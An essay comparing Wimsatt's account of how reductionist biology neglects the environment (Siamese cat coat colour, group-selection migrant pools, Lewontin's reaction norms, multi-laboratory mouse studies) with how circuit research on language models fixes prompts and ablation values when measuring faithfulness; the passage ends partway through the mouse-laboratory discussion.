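# Holding the environment constant: a bias of reductionist biology and its counterpart in neural network circuit research

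## System and environment in biology and in neural networks

Reductionist research explains what a system does by taking it apart and studying the parts. In biology this strategy is called methodological reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) describes it as the idea that biologists learn most by investigating living systems at the lowest possible level, in search of molecular and biochemical causes. Mechanistic interpretability, a young branch of AI research, applies much the same strategy to neural networks. Its practitioners look inside a language model for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour.

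Researchers who take a system apart usually control its surroundings. A biologist raises animals at one temperature, and a circuit researcher runs the model on one kind of sentence, because otherwise too much would change at once. But an explanation that holds under one set of conditions may describe the system, the conditions, or both, and more measurements under the same conditions will not settle which. The philosopher William Wimsatt argued that reductionist strategies in biology err systematically in this way. Whether circuit research shares the bias is a separate question, and answering it requires some vocabulary from both fields.

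### A gene that depends on temperature

The system is what someone wants to explain, and the environment is everything outside it that can affect what it does. The colouring of Siamese-type cats shows how easily a researcher can mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

*Colour Variants in Siberian Cats* (Górska, Zieniuk and Wojciechowska, 2026) reviews the genetics of coat colour. The *TYR* gene encodes tyrosinase, an enzyme that cats need to make pigment. One variant of the gene, written *c^s*, produces a form of the enzyme that becomes unstable above about 37 °C. A cat with two copies therefore makes pigment only in the cooler parts of its body, so its face, ears, paws and tail turn dark while its torso stays pale. Newborn kittens with two copies are nearly white all over because the womb has warmed them evenly, and their dark points develop gradually as they grow.

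Suppose a geneticist examined kittens only on the day of birth. Kittens with two copies of *c^s* would be white, kittens with the ordinary variant would be coloured, and the difference in the gene would account for the whole difference in coat. The claim "this variant makes cats white" would fit every observation but be false of every adult. The geneticist would also have trouble telling these kittens from true albinos, which some other breeds produce and whose variant yields no working enzyme, although experienced breeders can often see a little shading on a colourpoint newborn. The two mechanisms are different but give almost the same coat in the womb, and the results differ clearly only when the temperature changes.

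Within a single adult cat, the conclusion is the opposite. The ear and the flank carry the same gene, so temperature accounts for the difference between them and the gene for none of it. Both conclusions fit the data, and each depends on which factor varied in the comparison.

Researchers also choose where to draw the line between system and environment. A cat's environment is the womb or the room it is in, while the environment of a pigment cell in the cat's ear includes the rest of the cat, which supplies most of the heat. Similarly, a circuit's environment includes the rest of the neural network.

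### What a language model computes

A language model reads a stretch of text and scores every possible next piece of text. The most studied example in circuit research comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined GPT-2 small, an early model that is tiny by current standards. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI.

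The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each position in the prompt keeps its own list, called the residual stream, which the model's layers update in sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes information from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, where any later layer can use it.

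GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. A head at the final "to" assigns weights to the tokens so far, takes information from the heavily weighted ones and adds it to the stream at "to". The head computes which tokens to draw on separately from what to copy from them. Elhage and colleagues point out that without any heads, the model could only guess the next token from the current one. In this case the current token is "to", which doesn't indicate that "Mary" comes next.

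The heads in a layer work in parallel and their contributions simply add up. If $x_i$ is the stream entering the attention heads of layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer, then the stream leaving them is

$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

A researcher can therefore subtract one head's term from the sum, put something else in its place and run the rest of the model.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. For IOI, researchers usually measure the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer ("Mary") minus the score for the chosen wrong answer ("John"). Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong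 one. The right name still received only 49% of the probability on average, since many other words can follow "to". The logit difference ignores those words, as well as anything in the model that raises both names' logits by the same amount, so the choice of measure partly determines what counts as the behaviour.

### What a circuit is and how researchers test one

One can draw the whole model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

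Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand, working backwards from the logits. Most later work automates the search, and *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual method. The researcher assembles a set of prompts to represent the task. For each prompt, an algorithm scores every edge by the actual or estimated change in the output when that edge's information is removed. It averages the scores over all the prompts, then keeps as many of the top-ranked edges as the circuit needs to do well enough on prompts held back for testing.

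Rai and colleagues object to the averaging because it treats every prompt as an instance of one computation. The recipe never checks this assumption, and it cannot return two circuits if the model has two ways of doing the task. Similarly, averaging the colour of a cat's ear and flank would give a medium brown that appears nowhere on the animal.

To test a circuit, the researcher runs the model on a prompt and lets the circuit's components compute as usual. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, replacing its output with another value, typically one taken from a different set of inputs (the reference distribution). If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit was enough to produce the preference, at least with those values in place.

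Faithfulness puts a number on this. Write $m(M)$ for the full model's logit difference, $m(C)$ for the logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is left intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the "empty circuit", where the researcher has ablated every component. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.9 and the empty circuit 0.5. The circuit recovers 2.4 of the 3.0 points between the empty circuit and the full model, so its faithfulness is 0.80. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, prefer this form because 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one and 1 means that it matches the full model.

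The score can fall outside that range. It is below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty one, and it can exceed 1 if, for instance, the circuit leaves out heads that push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads. Whether a score of 1.2 is better than 1 depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, one that increases with the circuit's performance on the task and one that penalises departures from the full model in either direction.

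Some papers use the simpler ratio $m(C)/m(M)$, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the logit difference recovered. Wang and colleagues use this ratio when they report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, since the circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56. In the example above the ratio is 2.9/3.5, or 0.83, close to the 0.80 from the formula. The two can differ more if the replacement values come from prompts in which Mary does the giving, so that "John" is the right answer. The empty circuit then reproduces the model's answer to those prompts and scores about −3.5 on the original scale. If the circuit still scored 2.9, the ratio would remain 0.83 but the faithfulness would rise to 6.4/7.0, or 0.91.

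Other papers don't use the logit difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness as the divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, so the best possible score is 0. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

A highly faithful circuit may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical pathways, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit containing just one of them would pass the faithfulness test perfectly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also tests for completeness, which would reveal the omission. The test is to ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and check whether performance drops to the level of the empty circuit. In this example it would not, because the other pathway would still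 do the task.

### A circuit's two environments

The cat's pigment cell had two environments, the body around it and the room outside. A circuit also has two: an outer environment, which is the set of prompts on which researchers study it, and an inner one, which is the rest of the network. In ordinary use the rest of the network responds to each prompt along with the circuit, but during a test the researcher freezes it at replacement values. A faithfulness score therefore comes from one particular combination of prompts and replacement values, much as a newborn kitten's white coat comes from one particular temperature.

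There is some evidence that each of them matters. For prompts, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares the circuits that a search algorithm finds for single prompts built on different templates (fixed sentences with slots for names or other words). In two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, prompts for the same task gave visibly different circuits when the template changed. This held for IOI, for subject-verb agreement and for a task about which number is greater. The paper concludes that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, since nobody can list all possible templates. That conclusion may be too strong, because circuits with different edges could still carry out the same steps, and any algorithm that sorts edges into important and unimportant will classify borderline edges differently from one prompt to the next. But the result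 does show that a circuit found with one template can't be taken as the circuit for the task without further checks.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing that job took over. A head's contribution depends on the state of its neighbours, as the pigment cell's output depends on the warmth of the body around it. Miller and colleagues found that small, reasonable-looking changes in how one ablates the rest of the model can greatly shift a circuit's faithfulness. They conclude that published scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. Mueller and colleagues go further and argue that the replacement inputs largely define the task. If the replacement prompt swaps one name for a random one, the circuit has to rank the right name above a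 random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

Still, the mapping from biology is an analogy that has to be tested, and it fits badly in places. Temperature acts on the enzyme from outside, whereas a prompt is what the circuit processes. A critic can fairly object that new prompts change the task, which leaves nothing to call the "environment". The reply has to be that a prompt contains more than the task requires. IOI needs two names, one of them repeated, and a gift, but it does not need a store or a sentence that opens with "When". Nobody has precisely drawn the line between the task and the rest of the prompt. Rai and colleagues observe that circuit researchers do not specify their tasks formally and instead let a set of prompts stand in for the definition.

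Freezing the inner environment also creates a mismatch with natural conditions. A living cat's body is never held at the average state of other cats' bodies, so a frozen network is closer to tissue in a dish than to an organ in an animal. Biologists do learn from tissue in dishes. Wang and colleagues defend their narrow study of one task in one model by comparing it to research on model organisms, which has yielded discoveries that apply well beyond the species studied. The comparison is fair, but it raises the same question biologists face with any model organism, of how far the findings generalize.

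That question is unusually easy to test for circuits. A researcher can run the same network again on any prompt, with any replacement values, and change one thing at a time, whereas nobody can repeat the same kitten's development in a cooler womb. If circuits generally stayed faithful when the templates and replacement values changed, the analogy with biology would not be useful, but it has some use if they lose their faithfulness in ways that one could have predicted from what the original study held constant.

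## Simplifying the environment first: the heuristics and their biases

To predict where an explanation will fail, we need an account of how researchers arrived at it. Wimsatt first gave one in a 1980 essay on a dispute in evolutionary biology and restated it in a 2006 paper and a 2007 book. His account begins with researchers' own limits.

### Why researchers need shortcuts

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, complained that much philosophy of science assumes a Laplacean demon, an imaginary being that knows every fact and can finish any calculation. Advice for such a being is of little use to a scientist, who has to consider what data cost to collect and how long a calculation takes. Wimsatt's alternative comes from Herbert Simon, who studied human decision-making and argued that rationality is "bounded". People with limited time and information settle for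 a good enough answer, which they find using heuristics, rules that take little effort and often work.

Wimsatt likens heuristics to biological adaptations. In a 2008 review of the 2007 book for American Scientist, the philosopher Michael Ruse gives the example of plants that use shortening days as a sign of approaching cold. Day length is easier to detect than next month's weather. The rule can fail, since a cold spell can arrive while the days are still long. But its failures are systematic, and anyone who knew how the rule worked could predict that they would occur in years with an early frost. The rule is also good for only one purpose, so a plant that relied on day length to anticipate drought would do badly.

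Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, attributes the same properties to heuristics in general: they do not guarantee a correct solution, use few resources, fail systematically and suit particular purposes. He adds that a heuristic replaces the original problem with a related one that is easier to solve. The plant, for example, responds to light, although the cold is what will kill it. He warns that scientists make similar substitutions, then tend to forget them and announce that they have solved the original problem.

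Of these properties, systematic failure matters most here. It lets us predict which problems a heuristic will get wrong if we understand how the heuristic works, and infer from a set of errors biased in the same direction which heuristic probably produced them.

According to Wimsatt, reductionist heuristics err about the environment in particular because of the order in which researchers simplify. A researcher begins by choosing a system, which divides the world into that system and its environment. Both are too complicated to study in full, so the researcher has to simplify somewhere. A reductionist wants to explain the system by its parts and their interactions, and therefore simplifies the environment first and most severely, and the parts last.

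Wimsatt imagines a reductionist who starts by assuming that the system is uniform and unchanging. The analysis could not begin, because there would be no parts to analyse. Many researchers make the same assumption about the environment, however, and can still carry on with their work.

The bias depends on where researchers draw the boundary between system and environment, since most of the environment of a cat's pigment cell is part of the system for someone studying the whole cat. Wimsatt therefore thinks that redrawing the boundary and comparing the results may be one of the best ways to detect the bias.

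### Losing sight of the environment

Five of the twenty heuristics in Wimsatt's 2006 list directly concern the environment. They apply at different stages of research, so a single project can easily use all five.

In *contextual simplification*, the modeller simplifies the environment before the system, typically by treating the environment as uniform, constant or random. In Wimsatt's words, this often "legislates higher-level systems out of existence", since a model with featureless surroundings cannot represent a structure larger than the system itself. Modellers tend to keep this omission even when the model fits the data poorly, because of another habit on the list. When predictions fail, they usually assume that they described the parts too crudely, and they add detail there. The added detail may well improve the fit, which seems to confirm the diagnosis.

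In experiments, the corresponding heuristic is *environmental control*. The researcher holds the surroundings constant and varies the parts one at a time, "other things being equal". Wimsatt observes that the "other things" always include the environment. Such an experiment can't reveal that a part's effect depends on its surroundings. Its results will still look clean and replicate, so repeating it only increases confidence. The geneticist who examined kittens only on the day of birth could have gone through a thousand litters without learning that temperature mattered.

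Researchers who cannot control the environment may still fail to record it, an omission Wimsatt calls *focused observation*. The environment still varies and affects the results, but its effects appear in the data as unexplained scatter that is hard to distinguish from measurement error. *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, an online summary of the 1980 list with added examples, mentions drug toxicity studies that do not sample the subjects' gut bacteria, although these bacteria strongly affect how the body breaks down a drug. This is worse than control in one respect, because anyone who later suspects the unmeasured variable will have no data to check, whereas a paper's methods section normally gives the temperature at which the experimenter held the laboratory.

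In *locality of testing*, a theory's supporters test it only against small disturbances, only in the laboratory, or only on organisms bred for research. When the theory passes, people overestimate the range of conditions in which it holds. In one of Wimsatt's examples, a modeller nudges a system, sees it return to equilibrium and concludes that it is stable, though a larger push might have moved it to a different equilibrium. Another example, from the online summary, is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in weather too cold for its rubber seals to close quickly.

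The last of the five, *abstractive reification*, is the habit of recording only what all cases have in common. The resulting description is true of every case but leaves out the circumstances that would explain why the cases differ. Wimsatt borrows an example from the biologist Rudolf Raff. Evolutionary geneticists concentrate on genes that vary within a species and developmental geneticists on genes that do not, so the two groups have difficulty relating their findings. Wimsatt concedes that this habit can bias people who study wholes as much as it biases reductionists.

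Each of these heuristics also makes the errors of the others harder to notice. A researcher who has held temperature constant has little reason to record it. Without that record, nothing in the data suggests that temperature matters, so nobody thinks to test the theory in the cold. The choice of what to study can also hide errors. Gregor Mendel worked with 7 of 22 characters in his peas, picking ones that were constant enough to score reliably. Wimsatt suspects that Mendel thereby unintentionally excluded characters that would have varied with the plant's other genes. Those characters would have caused difficulties for his model, which has no place for such interactions. Wimsatt offers this as a personal observation, without documentation, but it shows how a researcher who sensibly wants clean data can end up selecting the cases that suit a theory.

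### From "held constant" to "makes no difference"

An experimenter who holds a factor constant learns nothing about what it does, and so cannot conclude that it does nothing. Jason Scott Robert's *Constant Factors and Hedgeless Hedges* (2003) examines this mistaken conclusion in developmental biology. On the usual account, a simple mass of cells becomes a complex organism by executing the genetic instructions of its species in a context-dependent way. To find out what the genes do, biologists keep the context the same and compare organisms whose genes differ, so that any consistent differences in the results go with differences in the genes. Robert objects that biologists then leave the context out of the explanation, as if the experiment had shown it to be unimportant. They still use the phrase "context-dependent", but it is what his title calls a hedgeless hedge, because it no longer affects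 what anyone investigates or concludes.

A little notation makes the gap visible. Suppose that an outcome $y$ depends on a part $s$ and an environmental factor $e$, so that $y = f(s, e)$. An experimenter who fixes $e$ at 1 measures only $f(s, 1)$. Now compare two possible laws:

$$y = s \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = s \times e.$$

The two laws predict the same measurements at $e = 1$, however large the sample. Their predictions differ at $e = 0$, where the part has no effect under the second law. In the experiment, the environment accounts for none of the variation under either law, because the experimenter held it constant.

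The gene does account for the differences among these organisms when they are raised in this way, and that is worth knowing. A geneticist might reply that nobody claimed more, which is correct as long as the qualification "raised in this way" is kept. But people drop the qualification when they shorten the result to "the gene for" something, and the shorter claim covers every environment.

Biologists can also leave the environment out of their vocabulary. Wimsatt calls this *descriptive localization*, describing a relation as if it were a property of one of the things related. His main example is fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. White fur helps a hare on snow but endangers it on bare ground, so the fitness of a white hare is a relation between the hare and where it lives. Biologists nevertheless slip into treating fitness as a property of the organism,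 or even of a single gene, and write $w(g)$ where they should write $w(g, e)$, with $e$ standing for the environment.

A description that omits the environment gives the right answers as long as the environment stays fixed, just as people can speak of an object's weight without mentioning a planet as long as nobody leaves the Earth. The error lasts because controlling the environment makes descriptive localization look justified, and the simplified description then contains nothing to suggest that anyone should vary the environment. In another 2006 paper, Wimsatt cites the philosopher Lenny Moss's catalogue of similar mistakes, in which people credit genes with properties that belong to the surrounding cell or to something larger.

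### How pooling migrants weakened group selection

Wimsatt developed this account to explain a particular failure in the theory of group selection. A gene might make its carriers help their group at some cost to themselves. Within any group, the carriers leave fewer offspring than neighbours who do not help, so the gene becomes rarer there. The biologist David Sloan Wilson explains in *What Bret Weinstein Gets Wrong About Group Selection* that the gene can still spread overall, because groups with more helpers may contribute more to the total population. The result depends on the balance between selection within groups and selection among them.

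By the 1970s most leading theorists thought that selection among groups was rarely strong enough to matter, and their mathematical models supported this view. The biologist Michael Wade then tested the idea on laboratory populations of flour beetles, sometimes setting selection among groups against selection among individuals. He found that selection among groups was powerful and could overwhelm opposing selection among individuals across a wide range of conditions. Because the models had implied otherwise, Wade went back and examined them.

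His 1978 survey covered twelve models, by both sympathisers and sceptics. Most of their simplifying assumptions differed, but five kept recurring. Every model contained at least three of these, and five models contained all five. Wimsatt describes each one as biologically unrealistic, and each by itself makes group selection look weaker. If the modellers had been simplifying at random, we would expect some of the popular assumptions to err in the other direction. Wimsatt took the pattern as a sign of a shared heuristic.

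The best known of these assumptions is the migrant pool. In *Group selection on a quantitative character*, Slatkin and Wade (1978) describe a common pool to which all populations contribute migrants and from which the colonists for each vacant site are drawn at random. In the alternative, migrants from one group travel together and found their own colony. Pooling treats the surroundings as random, which is one of the standard forms of contextual simplification. It looks like a harmless way to avoid tracking where each migrant goes.

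Consider two groups of equal size in which the helping gene has frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, and the variance between the groups is

$$\frac{(0.2 - 0.5)^2 + (0.8 - 0.5)^2}{2} = 0.09.$$

If all the migrants mix before settling, every new colony starts with the gene at a frequency of about 0.5, and the variance among colonies falls to roughly zero. If each group founds its own colony, the new colonies start at 0.2 and 0.8 and the variance stays at 0.09. The overall frequency is the same either way, but mixing removes the differences between groups that selection among groups requires.

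The consequences build up over several rounds. Suppose the group at 0.8 does better because of its helpers and so sends out twice as many migrants or founds twice as many colonies. The table leaves out the gene's losses within groups and assumes the colonies are large enough for chance to play no part.

| Round | Average frequency, migrants pooled | Variance between colonies, pooled | Average frequency, separate colonies | Variance between colonies, separate |
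|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

Selection among groups still occurs in the first round, because the better group contributes more to the pool, but pooling prevents it in later rounds. From then on, selection acts only within groups, where it works against the gene.

With small colonies, chance would restore some of the differences. If ten founders, each with two copies of the gene, come from a pool where one form has a frequency of 0.6, the variance between colonies is $0.6 \times 0.4 / 20 = 0.012$. Group selection can act on that variance, but it is only about a seventh of the 0.08 that remains when each group founds its own colony.

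Darwin's nineteenth-century critics raised a similar difficulty about individuals. Many people then believed that offspring were a blend of their parents, in which case variation would dwindle before selection could do much with it. Mendelian genetics removed the objection because genes pass intact from parent to offspring. A modeller who pools migrants in effect assumes blending inheritance for groups.

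Wimsatt thinks so many experts overlooked this partly because they pictured a group as a collection of individuals. Pooling loses no individuals, so on that picture nothing is missing. The agreement among the models was also misleading. Scientists reasonably trust a result more when several independent methods lead to it, a practice Wimsatt calls robustness analysis. But these twelve models shared a flaw, so they were not fully independent, and their agreement gave little more support than one model would have. Wimsatt uses the case to illustrate what he calls pseudorobustness.

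The direction of the errors is good evidence that they had a systematic cause, though habits of thought may not be the whole explanation. Differences between groups make the mathematics hard, so modellers looking for equations they could solve would tend to leave those differences out whatever they thought about groups, and later modellers may simply have copied earlier ones. This fits Wimsatt's view that people adopt heuristics because they save effort, but it leaves less for his "perceptual" bias to explain. Ruse also objects that Wimsatt treats the supporters of individual selection unfairly. John Maynard Smith, for instance, openly accepted that group selection was probably responsible for maintaining sexual reproduction. Even so, the argument made Ruse want to rethink the whole debate.

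Whether group selection is important in nature is a different matter. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, a sceptical essay, gives the condition for a helping gene to spread as

$$\frac{C}{B} < F_{ST},$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to the recipients and $F_{ST}$ measures how much more alike neighbours are than random members of the population. For the two groups above, $F_{ST}$ is the variance between them divided by the largest value it could have at that average frequency, or $0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36$. Helping would spread if it cost less than 36% of the benefit. With pooling and ten founders the threshold is only 5%. The essay takes the case of foxes that restrain their breeding to avoid famine, and considers it unlikely that real populations are structured enough to meet the condition.

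The sceptics may therefore have been right about foxes even though their models were poor evidence for it. Wade's beetle experiments don't settle the question. The beetles lived in laboratory populations that an experimenter had arranged, so locality of testing applies to those results too. Dimond, whose dissertation examines the controversy, reports that some biologists still find it contentious, while others consider it settled but disagree about how. We can safely draw the narrower conclusion that the models would have made group selection look weak whether or not it is weak in nature.

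### Looking inward and taking parts out

Wimsatt's list mixes several things a reductionist might do. Kaiser (2011), in *The Limits of Reductionism in the Life Sciences*, separates them by looking at how working biologists describe their methods. These biologists decompose a system into parts, focus on factors inside it, and study the parts in isolation. A researcher can do any of these without the others, and each carries different risks.

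Focusing on internal factors is closest to Wimsatt's concern. Kaiser's example is the contraction of a muscle fibre. Biologists explain it in detail by the interactions of molecules inside the fibre, which make thick and thin filaments slide past each other. Outside the fibre, a long chain of events produces a nerve impulse, carries it to the muscle and releases a chemical across a gap. The explanation reduces all of this to "an incoming neuronal signal".

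Explanations of this sort reduce the environment to one of two roles, if they include it at all. It may be an *input condition*, like the neuronal signal, which only has to be present at the start, or a *background condition*, which stays constant and goes unmentioned. Explanations of protein folding usually leave out the temperature, acidity and salt concentration, although the protein would not fold properly if they were wrong. In a prompt template, the fixed wording is a background condition, and the names that fill the slots are input conditions.

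Kaiser also distinguishes "internal" from "small". The molecules that carry signals between cells are as small as the molecules within them, but they come from outside. A biologist could therefore explain a cell's behaviour entirely in molecular terms and still give its surroundings full attention. This matters for Wimsatt's argument, because he regards the bias as an inevitable consequence of reductionist method. The neglect of the environment comes from the need to economise and an interest in what lies inside the boundary; explaining things by small parts does not logically require it.

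Kaiser takes studying parts "in isolation" to mean studying them outside the system they belong to, *in vitro* instead of *in situ*. Biologists rarely mean studying a part entirely alone, which would reveal almost nothing about how it interacts. A biochemist can mix two proteins in a tube and learn a good deal about how they bind, but parts may behave differently once they are back in place. Kaiser, following the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, uses the term "integrated systems" for those in which the organisation of the whole helps determine what each part does. The attention heads that took over when Wang and colleagues disabled neighbouring ones are a mild example from a neural network.

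A related error on Wimsatt's list is to study different parts under different conditions and assume that the results will still hold when combined. Each study may be sound by itself. The mistake appears only in the combined explanation, and no single experimenter is responsible for it.

### When the simplification is sound

Researchers still have to simplify, and a rule against holding anything constant would end experimental science. Decomposition has also succeeded too often for anyone to call it a mistake. Kaiser's paradigm case is sickle-cell anaemia. Biologists explain its symptoms by a mutation that alters haemoglobin, which changes the shape and elasticity of red blood cells. She notes that critics of reductionism mostly grant its past achievements, and that some consider it adequate for simple acute conditions such as appendicitis. They object to its use for complex diseases and tightly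 integrated systems.

Researchers can also largely ignore the surroundings of some systems. Many organisms keep their internal conditions steady across a range of environments. Within that range, leaving the environment out of the analysis introduces little error, because the organism has already compensated for it. But the researcher has to know what the range is, and someone has to vary the environment to find out.

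Early genetics offers an example of a justified simplification. At the start of the twentieth century, the problem of heredity covered both how parents pass on traits and how those traits develop in the embryo. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues made rapid progress by studying transmission alone, while critics complained that they had left out half the subject. According to Wimsatt, an argument that Hermann Muller published in 1922 settled the matter. Muller pointed out that mutations with very different effects on development were equally heritable. The pathways of transmission therefore had to be distinct from those of development, and geneticists could leave out development without affecting their account of transmission.

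Biologists later combined genetics with evolutionary theory but largely left out development, although how embryos develop is plainly relevant to how bodies evolve. Wimsatt thinks they corrected the omission only in the last decades of the twentieth century and after. He does not object to replacing a hard problem with an easier part of it if everyone recognises the replacement, but he complains that researchers too often present the solution as if it answered the original question.

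Wimsatt therefore advises keeping the heuristics and correcting for their biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the criticism as applying only to research that uses reductionist strategies *exclusively*. Besides redrawing the boundary of the system, Wimsatt recommends two checks. In robustness analysis, researchers test whether a result holds under different methods or assumptions, paying particular attention to whether those are really independent. In multilevel analysis, they apply the same heuristics at several levels of organisation at once. A modeller of group selection, for example, would treat the group both as the environment of its members and as a system with its own form of inheritance. Treating the group as a system makes it hard to overlook that pooling destroys the resemblance between parent and offspring groups.

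A sceptic could object that the charge of bias is too easy to make. Every study holds something constant, so a critic can always point to a neglected environmental variable, and Wimsatt doesn't estimate how often the neglect leads to a wrong answer. He works through one case in detail and illustrates the rest with brief examples. This is a weakness if one reads the list as a verdict on reductionist research, but it matters less if one reads it as a source of predictions. The account implies that researchers' errors will tend to attribute too much to the parts and too little to the surroundings, and that these errors will appear when someone varies whatever the original study held constant. Either prediction could be false in a given field.

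Testing these simplifications takes a lot of work, because each check brings back some of the work the heuristic was meant to avoid. Researchers can't vary everything, but if they know which simplifications went into a result, they can start with the few variables that the study fixed, left unrecorded or averaged away, and test others only when there is a reason to suspect them.

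## What standardised conditions have cost biology

Biologists have often repeated studies while varying what the original held constant, mostly with laboratory mice. They took differences between strains that looked reliable in one laboratory, measured them again elsewhere, and counted how often they reappeared. The results show what harm standardising the environment does and when that harm is small.

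### Two curves that cross

A reaction norm is a curve showing the trait that one genotype produces across a range of environments. *Classifying Measures of Biological Variation* traces the concept to R. Woltereck in 1909. For the Siamese-type cats, the curve would plot pigment against skin temperature and fall steeply near 37 °C, whereas it would be almost flat for a cat with the ordinary variant.

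The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that the usual statistical method for separating causes cannot recover such curves. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, writes the method's model as

$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e.$$

Here $Y$ is one individual's trait and $\mu$ is the population mean. $G$ is the mean of everyone with that individual's genotype, and $E$ is the mean of everyone in the same environment. $GE$, the interaction, is the effect of that combination of genotype and environment beyond their two separate effects, and $e$ is individual noise. An analysis of variance measures how much each term varies across the population, and the results are reported as the contributions of genes, environment and interaction.

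Suppose that 40% of fly larvae with genotype A survive in the cool and 60% in the warm, while for genotype B the figures are 30% and 70%. A survives better in the cool and B in the warm, by ten percentage points each. The table shows what an analysis of variance would report for equal numbers of A and B, leaving out individual noise.

| Larvae raised in the cool | Mean survival, A | Mean survival, B | Variance from genotype | Variance from temperature | Variance from interaction |
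|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 42 | 34 | 16 | 81 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 225 | 25 |
| 10% | 58 | 66 | 16 | 81 | 9 |
| 0% | 60 | 70 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The flies are the same in every row, and only the mix of temperatures changes. A geneticist in a cool laboratory finds that A is superior and that genotype explains all the variance. One in a warm laboratory also finds that genotype explains all the variance, but that B is superior. One who raises half the larvae at each temperature finds that genotype has no effect on average, although it matters at both temperatures.

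Lewontin therefore calls the analysis of variance a "local analysis", because its results depend on which genotypes and environments the population contains. A trait can have a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genetic differences account for all the variation, and still change completely in a new environment. Lewontin points out that inborn errors of metabolism would otherwise be incurable.

The method does work when effects are what statisticians call additive. If B's survival were ten points below A's at every temperature, the gap would be ten points in any mix of environments, and a local result would hold generally. Researchers often justify assuming additivity on the grounds that they found little interaction, but Lewontin considers this circular, since they usually miss most of the interaction when they test a narrow range of environments. In the second row of the table, interaction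 accounts for only 9 of the 106 units of variance, yet the ranking reverses in warm conditions.

Few biologists had measured reaction norms when Lewontin wrote. He plotted one set from a 1944 study of larval survival in many fruit fly genotypes at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, probably because of a single harmful gene. Most of the others differed in how they responded to temperature, and many of their curves crossed.

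An answer that holds in only one environment is often good enough. A breeder who will only ever keep flies in the cool should choose A. But it is a mistake to call A "the hardier genotype" without stating the temperature.

### The same strains in three laboratories

Mouse researchers compare inbred strains, whose members are genetically identical apart from sex, and attribute differences in behaviour between strains to genes. But each laboratory has its own air, noise and staff. In *Genetics of mouse behavior*, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999) tested whether strain differences that were reliable within one laboratory would also appear in others.

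They tested eight genotypes, among them several inbred strains and one strain with a disabled gene, at the same time in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. Crabbe (2004), in *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior*, describes the preparations, which took several hundred emails. The three laboratories used the same bedding, food, light cycle, cage-changing schedule, apparatus and test protocols. Each site bred some of its mice from matings set up on the same day and received others of the same age from a supplier. In all, 379 mice went through six tests:

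- movement in an open arena
- the elevated plus maze, where anxious mice avoid the arms without walls
- balancing on a rotating rod that speeds up
- learning to escape from water
- movement after an injection of cocaine
- choosing between alcohol and water

Strain had the largest effect in every task, except on one plus maze measure, the time spent in the open arms. Alcohol preference was especially stable, with the strains ranked in almost the same order at all three sites. Shipping made almost no difference to any measure, although many researchers had been sure that the stress changed how mice behave.

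The laboratory was the second most important variable. For example, mice seemed less anxious in the plus maze in Edmonton than elsewhere. A shift like this does little harm if it affects every strain equally, because the differences between strains stay the same. For many tests, however, the size of those differences also depended on the laboratory. Some strains responded differently to cocaine in Edmonton, and nobody could work out why.

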